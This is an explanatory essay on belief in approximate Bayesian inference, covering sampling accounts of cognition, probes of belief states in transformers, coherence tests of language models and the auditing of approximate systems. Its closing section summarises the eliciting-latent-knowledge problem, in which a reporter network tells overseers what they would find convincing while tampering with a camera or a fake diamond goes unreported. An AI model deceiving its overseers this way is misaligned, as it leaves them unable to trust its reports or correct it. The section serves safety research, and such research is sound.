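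Icard discusses several difficulties for his own view. One is that people shown a die with five red sides and one green side will always guess red. Somebody who guessed from a single sample would guess green one time in six, and somebody who went with the majority of three samples would guess green about 7% of the time (Icard's figure of one in 54 is too low). So sampling can't explain every judgment under uncertainty. Another difficulty is that a person might keep imagining a snake reciting Shakespeare without expecting it to happen.

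It is also hard to treat an agent's sampling tendency as its belief when the agent deliberately samples disasters more often than they occur. A hiker who sees a snake may immediately imagine a bite, though she would say on reflection that most snakes there are harmless. Icard suggests that her tendency to imagine a bite may be her real degree of belief, since it guides her reaction. That is plausible if she reacts to the imagined bite directly. But the operator of the nuclear plant could sample dangerous temperatures half the time and weight the samples to correct for this. Her tendency to sample danger would be 50%, but it wouldn't guide her action, so it would fail Icard's own third condition.

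Icard's account also makes incoherent beliefs impossible, because tendencies to produce samples automatically obey the rules of probability. People judge that more English words end in "ing" than have "n" as their second-to-last letter, which can't be true because every word ending in "ing" has "n" in that position. Icard would say that they used two separate samplers when they needed one. This explains the error, but it moves the fault from the beliefs to the choice of procedure, where probability theory gives less guidance.

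### Whether approximating Bayes counts as being Bayesian

The philosopher Arnon Levy argues in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational?* that even if the sampling account of the brain is right, it doesn't show that people are rational in the Bayesian sense. His main example is a model in which people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall by running rough physical simulations in their heads. People's answers fit an estimated three to seven runs. Later experiments found that people commit the conjunction fallacy in this kind of task. For example, they may rate a tower as more likely to fall with its red bricks landing in front of the blue ones than to fall at all. Other researchers explained this by supposing that people simulate only part of the scene. Levy accepts this explanation for the sake of argument, but replies that explaining a fallacy doesn't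 make it rational.

Levy thinks a defender who answers that people are at least "approximately" rational may be misusing the word. We normally call a method an approximation if somebody chose it to solve a problem with less computation, or if it comes very close to the solution under known conditions. A physicist's simulation of planetary orbits usually meets both criteria. The mind typically meets neither, because people don't choose their mental algorithms and a handful of samples is far fewer than any physicist would accept.

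The strength of this reply depends on whether people's choices or their degrees of belief have to be close to correct. A single sample is nearly useless for estimating a probability, but Vul and colleagues showed that it is much more useful for choosing an action. A few samples can therefore bring people close to the best choices while leaving them far from the right degrees of belief. Levy is asking about beliefs, so his conclusion stands.

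It applies less easily to machines. An engineer who writes a Metropolis program does choose it because it takes less computation than the exact method, and training pushes a prior-fitted network towards the exact answer. Such systems approximate a posterior in the ordinary sense of "approximate". But that describes their design, and a particular output may still be far from the posterior.

Another defence, the *resource-rational* view, uses a different standard, on which people are rational if they make the best use of limited time and computing power. Levy replies that this concerns how to pursue one's goals, whereas he asked whether people's beliefs fit the evidence. Hacking's example shows the difference, since it can be sensible not to compute the digit of π even though 10% isn't the probability that follows from the definition.

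Bayesian psychologists can also say that they never claimed people are rational without qualification. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) argued that optimal behaviour isn't defined until someone specifies the problem and the agent's assumptions, so a Bayesian model is an empirical hypothesis about what problem people are solving. Bowers and Davis (2012), who oppose this position, summarised it in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*. On their account, few if any researchers hold that the mind actually performs or approximates Bayesian calculations. If so, Levy's argument does little to undermine the researchers' position, but the beliefs implied by their models are then part of the psychologist's description and needn't correspond to anything in the person's head. Rahnev (2019), in *The Bayesian brain*, would keep the term "Bayesian brain" for the stronger view that brains really are Bayesian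 machines, and says there is currently no evidence for that view.

### Reading beliefs from behaviour

If we can't settle what is in the agent's head, we could define belief by what the agent does. Frank Ramsey, a founder of subjective probability theory, tied a degree of belief to how far someone is prepared to act on it. Later theorists calculated degrees of belief from a person's preferences among gambles, the odds she considers fair, or whatever combination of beliefs and desires makes the best sense of her behaviour. Icard notes that these methods work even for agents with no probabilities in their heads, but that the resulting numbers may differ from whatever produces the behaviour.

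The doctor who announces a 90% probability of illness after a positive test shows the problem. She may accept all three percentages and have made a mistake. But her answer is also exactly right for someone who thinks that one person in three has the condition:

(1/3 × 0.90) / (1/3 × 0.90 + 2/3 × 0.05) = 0.90

An observer can't tell from this one judgment whether she made a bad inference or a good inference with a different model. He could ask her how common the condition is. If she says 1%, he can rule out good inference with a different model, as long as her answer comes from the same model as her diagnosis.

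A stricter definition looks at internal states as well. An interpretation gives each physical state m of a system a distribution over hypotheses, P_m(h), and states how probable each input s would be under each hypothesis. Under that interpretation, the system is a Bayesian reasoner if, whenever a possible input s moves it from state m to state m′,

P_m′(h) = P_m(h) × P(s | h) / (sum over all hypotheses of the same product)

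The state must change the way the corresponding belief should change under Bayes' rule. If the hidden quantity itself changes over time, the condition also includes a step that predicts its next value. Researchers who study transformers look for something similar when they search for belief states inside them.

Suppose a dial moves up one notch when a coin lands heads and down one when it lands tails. We can interpret notch d as odds of 1.5ᵈ in favour of the theory that heads come up 60% of the time, against the theory that they come up 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the correct odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the dial meets the condition exactly. It also does so if the theories are 70% and 30% and notch d means odds of (7/3)ᵈ. Notch 2 therefore represents a 69% belief in the favoured theory on the first interpretation and an 84% belief on the second.

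Even a stone passes the test if we interpret its only state as complete certainty about one hypothesis, because no possible evidence changes a belief of 100%. The equation is therefore not enough to determine which belief a system has, or even whether it has any. We also need other facts, such as what the designer intended the dial to measure, what evolution selected a mechanism to do, or how the rest of the system uses the state.

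An observer who only wants to predict an agent's behaviour may not need to identify its belief. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt derive theoretical bounds on how well she can do this from past behaviour alone.

The medical case illustrates why the answer is a range. Suppose an agent infers exactly, and an observer who knows its utilities watches it choose before the test, after positive results and after negative ones, at many prices for a scan. From these choices, she can work out all three percentages in its model. Now the hospital introduces a second test with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, and a patient tests positive on both. The agent's belief is 76.6% if it thinks the tests make their errors independently, but still 15.4% if it thinks the second test always repeats the first. Depending on how the two tests'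 errors are related, the belief can be anywhere from 13.9% to 100%.

The observer can therefore be sure that an agent with a 10% threshold will order a scan. If the threshold is 50%, she can't predict what it will do, however many single-test decisions she has watched.

An approximate algorithm adds uncertainty that this calculation leaves out. Suppose the scan machine treats the tests as independent and still simulates only 100 patients. In about 35% of runs, no simulated patient tests positive twice, so the machine has no samples to estimate from and does whatever its programmer chose for that situation. With a single test, this happens only about once in 400 runs, so the observer may never have seen it. Even if she knows the machine's world model perfectly, she could be surprised by what the machine does.

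### Out of reach, or not there

Some beliefs are inaccessible only because they are hard to compute. In a 100 by 100 grid, the scores and the evidence determine the exact probability that a certain pixel is black, just as the definition of π determines its digits. But a system that approximates hasn't computed that probability, so an inspector won't find it by looking inside the system.

An inspector can usually access a computed belief easily if she can record the algorithm's output. Measuring a tendency to sample takes more work because one run isn't enough to reveal it. To measure the scan machine's tendency to within about one percentage point, she would need around 1,300 simulated patients who test positive. But she wouldn't have to solve any problem that was too hard for the machine.

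In other cases, there is no belief to find. A network trained to predict outcomes directly, with no separate model, has no implied beliefs beyond its predictions. No single probability fits the scan machine's choices at both the 5% and 10% thresholds.

Belief propagation leaves a different kind of gap. In the triangle whose pairs tend to differ, an inspector might want to know what probability the system assigns to all three variables being the same. The model implies about 0.003%, but the system's tables give no answer because no joint distribution agrees with all of them. Running the algorithm for longer would not supply an answer.

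## Beliefs found inside trained transformers

A transformer trained only to predict its next input comes with no written model from which an inspector could work out what it ought to believe. Researchers can solve this problem by generating the training data themselves. Because they know which process produced each sequence, they can calculate what an ideal observer would believe after every input, then search the trained network for that belief.

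They usually choose a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a visible symbol, or *token*, at each step. The probabilities of the next move and the next token depend only on the current state. The *belief state* is the posterior over the hidden state after a sequence of tokens. If the observer gives state i the probability η(i) and then sees the token x, the new probability of state j is

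η′(j) = Σᵢ η(i) × P(x, j | i) / P(x)

P(x, j | i) is the probability that the process, starting in state i, emits x and moves to j. P(x) is the sum of the numerators over all j.

Suppose a process endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle started gives each of the three steps a 1/3 probability of coming next. If she then sees 1, 0, it is equally likely that the 0 was the random digit and another 0 comes next, or that the 1 was the random digit and another 1 comes next. She still gives 0 and 1 a 50% chance each, as she did at the start, but her belief state has changed. At the start, the probability that the next two digits would both be 0 was 1/6, and now it is zero. A predictor that kept only its next-token probabilities would lose this information and make worse predictions later.

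Exact inference is easy here because a hidden Markov model is a chain, so each token takes only a few multiplications. These experiments therefore show what networks do when the implied belief is easy to compute.

### A fractal in the residual stream

This line of research began with *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024). The paper's main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. The belief state is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

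They trained a small transformer to predict the next token, without showing it the hidden states. They then recorded its *residual stream*, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. This vector had 64 numbers. A *probe* is a simple model that learns to read a quantity from such activations. Theirs was a linear regression from the 64 numbers to the three probabilities, and its outputs reproduced the fractal in detail.

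A flexible enough probe can find patterns that mean little, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal appeared gradually during training. A probe fitted to 20% of the data still worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the probe's outputs collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

Even so, Mess3 is a fairly weak test. Its next-token probabilities are normally enough to determine the belief state, so any network that predicts well must encode the belief in some form. A second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ, was a harder test because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. The probe failed on each layer separately but succeeded on all the layers combined. Distances between the points it found closely followed distances between the true belief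 states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and followed differences in next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31).

So the network retained information it didn't need to predict the next token. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether it used this information to update its beliefs. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. A linear probe can therefore miss a belief that a network handles correctly.

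### Why attention computes something else first

The exact update works one token at a time. To find the belief after ten tokens, an observer needs the belief after nine, and how much the tenth token should change that belief depends on what the belief is. Transformers instead process all positions in parallel. *Attention*, which moves information between positions, adds to each position a weighted average of vectors from that position and earlier ones. In the first layer, each vector depends only on a token and its position, because the network has not yet computed any beliefs.

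Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what such a layer can compute instead. They trained transformers with a single layer on many versions of Mess3 and found that attention approximates

P(state now) + Σ over tokens so far [P(state now | that token alone) − P(state now)]

Each token contributes the correction that would be right if it were the only evidence, and attention adds the corrections up.

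In one version of Mess3, the hidden state has a 70% chance of staying the same at each step and a 15% chance of moving to each of the other two. The new state emits its own token 60% of the time and each of the other two tokens 20% of the time. A single token raises the probability of its own state from 33.3% to 60%, a correction of 26.7 percentage points. The correction shrinks to 55% of its previous size with each later step, because the state may have changed since. The table shows the probability of a state after its token has appeared several times in a row.

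| Repetitions | Exact belief | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 73.5% | 74.7% |
| 3 | 78.8% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 80.8% | 87.2% |
| very many | 81.8% | 92.6% |

The sum overshoots because it gives the fourth token the same weight whether or not the first three have already made the state likely. The sum is not always a probability. If the state stays the same 90% of the time, three repetitions give 102%. The points just after attention therefore also form a fractal, but a different one from that of the belief states.

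The rest of the layer is an *MLP*, a small network that processes each position separately. It stretches some parts of the intermediate pattern and compresses others until the pattern closely matches the exact belief states. The MLP can move each region of the pattern to the right place because the regions stay well separated. Piotrowski and colleagues could not fully describe the mapping it learns. A probe applied between attention and the MLP would recover a recognisable but distorted belief, while one applied after the MLP would recover nearly the right one.

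Their evidence goes beyond a probe, because the theory predicts the trained network's inner workings in advance. In the 70% version, it predicts that attention to a token falls to 55% of its previous value with each step back, and the measured attention was close to that. It also correctly predicts that the vectors for the three tokens point to the corners of a triangle. But the input vectors at the first two positions pointed the opposite way from the prediction, which nobody has explained, and the match became worse when states emitted their own token much more than 60% of the time.

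They also tested a prediction about *attention heads*, the units that each compute one weighted average. If the hidden state changes at every step, seeing a state's token one step ago makes that state less likely now, while seeing it two steps ago makes it more likely. A single head can't produce these corrections because they alternate in sign and attention weights can't be negative. As predicted, networks with one head performed worse on such data and learned an incomplete pattern, while networks with two heads succeeded by using one for the positive corrections and the other for the negative ones.

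This shows that the architecture limits which beliefs a network can compute. But it compares networks that were trained separately. Piotrowski and colleagues relied on weights, attention patterns and head counts, and did not report editing a trained network's activations to see how changing a belief affects its predictions.

### The sign of the evidence without the amount

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, edited activations. They trained 45 networks, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three tokens in random order. One token represents a parent, which is plus or minus with equal probability. The other two represent its children, each of which matches the parent with probability p. Each of three families had its own tokens and its own value of p (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9). For one family, training never required a network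 to predict the parent after both children, so they could test whether it had learned a general rule from the other two families.

When p is 0.8 and one child is plus, the odds that the parent is plus are 4 to 1 (80%). If two children are plus, the odds are 16 to 1 (94%), and if the two disagree, the odds are even (50%). In log-odds, each child adds or subtracts log 4.

In the trained networks, attention roughly averaged the vectors of the tokens seen so far. The average of two vectors that both point towards plus is about as long as either one, so the component of the residual stream that carried the belief took only three values: plus, minus and zero. Reading the belief there would give the same answer whether the correct probability was 80% or 94%.

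The networks recovered the difference later, from a part of the vector unrelated to plus or minus. This part encodes which member of the family each token represents. The three identity vectors add up to zero, so the average of any two is minus half the third, and this part of the residual stream is shorter after two tokens than after one. The final *LayerNorm* rescales the whole vector to a standard size, so when the identity part is shorter, it magnifies everything more, including the belief. For example, if the belief part has length 1 and the identity part shrinks from 3 to 1.5, the belief is about 1.75 times as large after rescaling as it would have been without the shrinkage.

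In the family with incomplete training, the networks were accurate after one child but gave too little weight to a second. The vector shrank only 67% as much as in the other two families, so the rescaling magnified the belief too little.

Mohammadpour and Franke then pushed the residual stream along the belief direction and measured the networks' predictions for the parent and an unseen child. If the parent's probability of being plus rises to 90% and p is 0.8, the probability that the unseen child is plus should be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. The two predictions moved together approximately as this rule requires, most closely when p was 0.9. So the networks used what the analysis had found. But the sign and strength of the belief they acted on came from different parts of the vector, so the belief was not located at a single point in the network.

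### Editing one belief at a time

A joint belief about several things can require many more numbers than separate beliefs about each. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of simple random processes, each of which takes the other's output as its input. One pair has 12 joint hidden states, counting the stored output that passes between the processes, so a general belief about them needs 11 numbers. But an observer who sees both outputs and starts with independent beliefs about the two processes can update each belief separately without error, and then needs only five numbers. Mean-field inference also treats unknowns as independent, but here the independence follows from the model.

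A four-layer transformer trained on this pair kept the two beliefs in separate parts of its residual stream, and linear probes recovered both with an R² of at least 0.992. This is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because probes also reached an R² of at least 0.83 on an untrained network when the researchers swapped the processes' roles. The sequences were only eight tokens long, and even a random network passes on a good deal of information about them. The drop in the probes' error during training, by a factor of 40 to 280, is better evidence of learning.

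To test whether the network used these beliefs, the researchers replaced its belief about one process with the belief from an unrelated sequence and left its belief about the other process unchanged. They then compared its prediction with the exact Bayesian prediction for the new pair of beliefs. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the correct one. Partial edits produced correspondingly intermediate predictions, so the network had apparently learned a general relationship rather than a list of cases.

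The method did not always work on other data. In two pairs that included a different two-state process, three of the four edits closed between 69% and 90% of the gap, but the fourth moved the prediction further from the target (−41%). A refined edit that avoided disturbing the other belief raised that figure to only 14%. Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why the fourth edit failed.

They also found that the directions a probe reads may differ from those that influence the output. Probes sometimes picked up faint patterns that mirrored the belief but had little effect on predictions. To make successful edits, they had to fit a separate map from beliefs to activations, and its directions hardly overlapped with the probe's. A probe can therefore have a high R² even when editing along its directions has almost no effect on the output.

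Ehrlich and colleagues made the successful edits after the last layer, just before the network turns its activations into predictions. These edits show that the predictions depend on the beliefs, but they don't show that the network uses its belief after one token to compute its belief after the next.

In another set of processes, hiding one process's outputs raised the number of dimensions needed for the exact beliefs from about 8 to about 22, because the beliefs about the two processes no longer separated. Networks trained on the partial data also used more dimensions, about 27 on average instead of 16. Ordinary text leaves out most of what caused it, so researchers can't assume that a language model's beliefs will separate as neatly.

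### When nobody knows the right posterior

Nobody can calculate the correct belief state for a large language model, because nobody knows the process that generates human writing. Shai and colleagues add that a full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could store it only in compressed form.

A language model has implied beliefs in one sense, because its next-token probabilities determine a probability for every later token. Computing one of these exactly means summing over all the text that might come in between. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a gap of ten tokens can be filled in about 10⁴⁷ ways. These probabilities describe what the model would write, which may differ from what the evidence supports.

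Researchers can still check whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. If the answers violate a rule that holds for every posterior of a given kind, they can't come from a posterior of that kind. Passing the test proves much less, because consistent beliefs can still be wrong.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied this idea to *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. They considered *exchangeable* data, whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. For such data a Bayesian must satisfy the *martingale property*, which says that the prediction for the next item is the same as the prediction for any later item:

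P(item n+1 = z | first n items) = P(item n+k = z | first n items)

In other words, the current prediction must equal the average of the possible next predictions, weighted by their probabilities. In the earlier coin example, seven heads in ten flips gave the next flip a 2/3 probability of heads. If it lands heads, the prediction rises to 9/13, and if it lands tails, it falls to 8/13. The average is 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3, the same as before the flip. If imagining the next flip changed an observer's average prediction, she would be learning from made-up data.

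To run the test, Falck and colleagues gave a model a series of outcomes, let it generate many continuations, checked whether its predictions drifted, and compared the results with those of a Bayesian reference model. After 50 coin flips and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the expected range, but GPT-4 often did not. Drift was more common after 100 generated flips. With normally distributed numbers, every model they reported results for except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases. In some models, uncertainty shrank too slowly as the number of examples grew.

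They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The results rule out exact Bayesian inference for exchangeable data in the models tested, which included Llama 2 and Mistral and are all several generations old. But an approximate reasoner will also fail over a long enough sequence because, as they point out, small errors accumulate. If a model departs from Bayesian prediction 1% of the time, it has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. A Bayesian who suspected that someone might swap the coin would also fail, because her predictions for distant flips would drift towards 50%.

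Another way to test coherence is to ask a model directly for probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that the answers often broke the rules of probability in the same systematic ways as people's. When they repeated a question, the answers varied most for events of middling probability and least for those near 0% or 100%. People's answers show the same pattern, as would estimates based on a few samples, because the number of heads in ten flips varies more for a fair coin than for one that nearly always lands heads. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the sampling account of human judgment may also explain the models' errors. The evidence is indirect, because estimates near 0% or 100% have less room to vary however they are produced.

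### How coherent current models are

The models have improved a good deal since then. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current ones on the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ over z of P(z) × P(X | z)

In one problem, news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and some sources are more careful than others. Given their track records, the plant has a 30.7% chance of closing, and one newspaper has a 25.8% chance of being a careful source. If the newspaper is careful, the chance of closure is 11.4%, and if it is careless, 37.4%. These probabilities are consistent, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked a model for each probability in a separate conversation, so that it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another, and then compared the chance of closure it gave directly with the chance its other answers implied.

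The table gives the gaps in log-odds. Near a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate random variation from persistent inconsistency. An asterisk marks persistent inconsistency that is statistically distinguishable from zero. Persistent inconsistency is given as a root mean square, which gives large gaps extra weight, so it can exceed the average gap.

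| Model | Average gap | Persistent part | Variation with wording | Average error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08* | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27* | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28* | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35* | 0.64 | 0.50 |

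For the two most coherent models, the average gap was less than two percentage points. Their answers were much less accurate than they were coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average gap, although some of that error came from how it translated words such as "usually" into numbers.

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's answers mostly scatter around consistent values, so averaging repeated answers would help. Averaging would leave most of Gemini's inconsistencies in place, and no fixed correction would remove them because they differ from question to question.

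Nearly all the gaps came from problems that describe the evidence in words or combine several claims. When a simpler problem stated every number, all seven models usually calculated the answer almost exactly. In one problem, technicians had charged some batteries slowly, and DeepSeek had to say what share would keep their capacity if every battery were charged slowly. Its answers to the component questions correctly implied 60.5%, but its direct answer was 67.35%, the share among batteries that were actually charged slowly. That share is higher because the technicians had mostly chosen slow charging for batteries from a better production line.

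Large gaps were a useful sign of error. In every model, answers with a gap above 0.5 had at least twice the average error of answers with a gap below 0.1. This is partly inevitable, since two answers that disagree can't both be right, but the gap doesn't show which one is wrong. In Gemini's most inconsistent cases, the answer implied by its other answers was closer to the truth 64% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude Haiku. Longer reasoning didn't make the models more coherent.

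The comparison uses only 95 problems, and the models ran at different levels of reasoning effort. Most differences between neighbouring models in the table are too small to be reliable.

### Whether a model acts on the probability it states

Potash asked only for probabilities, so the results don't show whether the models would act on them, but the gaps could still matter for decisions. On problems that combine several verbally described claims, Gemini's average gap was 0.64. With a gap of that size, Gemini could answer 50% directly while its other answers imply about 65%. An agent that takes a precaution only above 60% would then take it or not depending on how someone divided up the question.

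To compare a model's stated probability with its choices, a researcher could offer it insurance against a loss at various prices and find the highest price it accepts. Suppose a model gives a 15% probability to a loss of $100. If it maximises expected money and acts on that probability, it should pay up to $15. If it pays no more than $5, it may be acting on a probability of 5%, or it may give the loss less weight than the researcher assumed. To help separate these explanations, the researcher can tell the model that the loss has a 15% chance and repeat the offer. If it now pays up to $15, it was probably acting on a different probability before. If it still pays no more than $5, it may have been acting on its stated probability.

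The model would have to do the same amount of reasoning for the statement as for the choice. The models in Potash's test produced between about 400 and 17,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, so a stated probability may come from a long written calculation. A model that chooses quickly, without that calculation, may act on a different computed belief, as the scan machine does when it simulates 100 patients instead of 100,000.

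## Explaining and auditing a system that infers approximately

An auditor can examine a system's model, its inference algorithm and its past outputs, but a fault in one may not be visible in the others. Suppose the scan machine's model gives the test a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the real rate is 20%. The chance of illness after a positive test is then 4.3% rather than 15.4%, so with a 10% threshold the machine should not order a scan. The auditor can discover the error by comparing the model with hospital records, because the model predicts that 5.85% of patients will test positive and nearly 21% actually do. Reading the sampling program or watching it simulate 100,000 patients would not reveal the error, because the program would reliably compute the figure its model implies, about 15.4%.

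If the model is right but the machine simulates only 100 patients, the model will match hospital records, and the auditor will wrongly expect a scan every time. To find this fault, she has to read the program, or run the machine on the same patient repeatedly and notice that its decision changes.

| Fault | Reading the model | Reading the algorithm | Recording the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model contains a wrong percentage | reveals it, given good records | reveals nothing | reveals it only if someone finds out which patients were ill |
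| The sampler stops too early | reveals nothing | reveals it | reveals it over many runs |
| The sampler stays in one peak | may show that there are several peaks | may show that crossing between them is hard | reveals nothing if every run finds the same peak |
| Learned parameters offset the algorithm's errors | misleads | reveals nothing on its own | shows good results |

The last row includes Kulesza and Pereira's system, which gave the correct label although its model implied the opposite one.

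An auditor who has both the model and the algorithm can run her own copy of the system, but its answers don't show which parts of the evidence mattered or why.

### Explaining a model that people can read

Variable elimination is slow on densely connected networks, but a patient person can follow it because each step removes one named variable. Belief propagation and sampling are faster but much harder to follow, since a list of messages or visited states contains no recognisable chain of reasons. Sevilla (2021), in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, notes that the nodes and parameters of these networks have clear meanings, but that large networks are still daunting. He proposes breaking the calculation into *arguments*, each of which follows the evidence along a route through the network to the variable in question.

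Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, describe a version of the method and test it. At each step of an argument, the program multiplies a node's table by the evidence that has arrived so far and sums out everything except the next variable. It then divides by the same sum without the evidence, to separate what the evidence adds from what the table contributes anyway:

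effect on X = Σ (table × evidence) / Σ table

In the medical case, a positive test has an effect of 0.90 on "ill" and 0.05 on "not ill". The argument multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 99 by the ratio of these effects, 18, which gives the correct probability of illness, 15.4%. The argument's *strength* is log 18, or about 2.9. The program uses the word "strongly" for any change in log-odds between 1 and 10, so the patient would read that illness has become strongly more likely. This is true, but the patient is still probably healthy, and someone who read only the words could easily conclude that the patient is probably ill.

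Some pieces of evidence have to appear in the same argument. For example, suppose a light comes on only if two fair coins both land heads. The prior odds that it is on are 1 to 3. Heads on either coin alone multiplies the odds by 3, which correctly gives 50%. If both coins land heads, the light is certain to be on, but treating the coins as separate arguments would multiply the odds by 9 and give only 75%. The program therefore compares the effect of the combined argument with the product of the separate effects, and separates the arguments only if the two are close.

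In ASIA, a small textbook network about lung disease, the program combines an abnormal X-ray with the absence of tuberculosis. The X-ray is evidence that the patient has either tuberculosis or lung cancer, so ruling out tuberculosis makes cancer more likely.

A list of arguments is useful to an auditor only if the arguments add up to roughly the right answer. In an early version of the method, the median error relative to exact inference on the ASIA network was 0.15 in log-odds, enough to turn 50% into 54%. On a larger network called CHILD, the results were off by about 0.5, which turns 50% into 62% and suggests a systematic fault.

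For the later evaluation, Sevilla and colleagues ran 200 random queries on each of seven networks with 5 to 37 nodes. The average error ranged from 7 to 14 percentage points and did not clearly grow with network size. The explanations ranked the answers well, with rank correlations of at least 0.92, but tended to overstate the strength of the evidence. Errors of this size would matter to anyone auditing a decision that depends on a threshold. If the arguments add up to 15%, the system may well have computed 5%, and with a 10% threshold it would then do the opposite of what the explanation suggests.

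Sevilla and colleagues measured these errors against belief propagation, which is itself approximate on networks with loops. This is the right comparison for an auditor who wants to explain what a system running belief propagation computes. An auditor who wants to know what the model implies has to account for belief propagation's own error as well as the explanation's.

She wouldn't have needed an approximation on any of the seven networks, because none had a treewidth above 4, which means variable elimination never needs a table of more than five variables. The explanations are harder to compute than the answers, since the program has to consider routes through the network and combinations of routes, and the number of these grows extremely fast. Sevilla and colleagues recommend the explanation method for networks of around 20 nodes with a treewidth of 2, so at present it becomes impractical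 well before exact inference does.

They also tested the explanations on 25 people with backgrounds in computer science and engineering, and dropped four who had misunderstood the task or rushed through it. The rest rated how well each explanation helped them understand why a probability had changed in the ASIA network. The new method scored 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for both a plain statement of the change and an earlier explanation method. When participants chose the most helpful explanation, the new method received 27 of 41 votes.

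This shows that people found the arguments helpful, but an auditor needs more. Nobody asked the participants to predict the network's answer in a new case or to find a deliberately falsified table entry. A fluent explanation with an error of 14 percentage points might receive the same ratings as an exact one.

### Facts that a predictor uses but doesn't report

A neural network has no named nodes from which to build such arguments. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives an example of what people may then lack. Suppose a civilisation invents machine learning before Newtonian mechanics and trains a network on a few hundred days of observations of the planets. The network might predict their positions accurately for many days ahead, but those predictions would not give anyone a theory of gravity.

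Christiano had raised the general problem in 2020. He called information *accessible* if people can check it, or if the simplest model that provides the information they can check also provides this information correctly. What Alice will say tomorrow is accessible, because people can wait and listen. What she is thinking may be inaccessible, even if a network represents her thoughts to predict her words. People could train the network to describe those thoughts, but they could reward it only for descriptions that seem right to them. A network that gave the description they would find most convincing would do at least as well as one that reported what it had represented.

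*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes this problem more precise with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. A network, the *predictor*, receives the first part of a video and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the rest. A search program looks for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a false picture. People therefore want to train an additional part of the network, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

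To analyse the problem, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both do inference in Bayesian networks, but with different nodes. The predictor might have a node for the contents of every point in space, while a person has a single node for the diamond's location. They compare two possible reporters:

- A *direct translator* works out the values of the person's nodes from the predictor's nodes.
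- A *human simulator* looks only at the actions and the video, including the predicted part, and works out what a person would believe after seeing them.

People can answer reliably only in cases they understand, and both reporters agree in those cases. Training on such cases therefore gives no clear reason to expect one reporter rather than the other. The reporters differ when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, and then only the direct translator reveals it.

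Christiano and colleagues expect real networks to be messier than tidy Bayesian networks, and they treat the simple picture as a test that any dependable training method should pass. This is a reasonable way to rule out methods, but it gives little information about how often a reporter trained in practice would be a human simulator.

### When there is no answer to translate

In the simplest version, the predictor calculates the probability of every possible world. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an approximate algorithm would be more realistic. If the predictor uses one, a direct translator can be truthful and still give a badly wrong answer.

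Suppose the predictor's network and the evidence imply a 90% probability that a burglar has replaced the diamond. The table shows three ways the reporter could respond.

| What happens | Implied belief | Computed belief | Reported belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor finds the burglary and the reporter translates it | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The predictor finds the burglary and the reporter simulates a person | 90% | 90% | 2% |
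| The predictor misses the burglary and the reporter translates what it finds | 90% | 2% | 2% |

The report is 2% in both of the last two cases, but the remedies differ. A better reporter would help only if the predictor had found the burglary. Otherwise even a perfect reporter would have nothing better to report, and the predictor would need more accurate inference. Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure to elicit knowledge only if the predictor had the right answer, so their problem doesn't cover a burglary that the predictor missed. They do mention that a clever person might fool the predictor too, and then the direct translator would also answer incorrectly.

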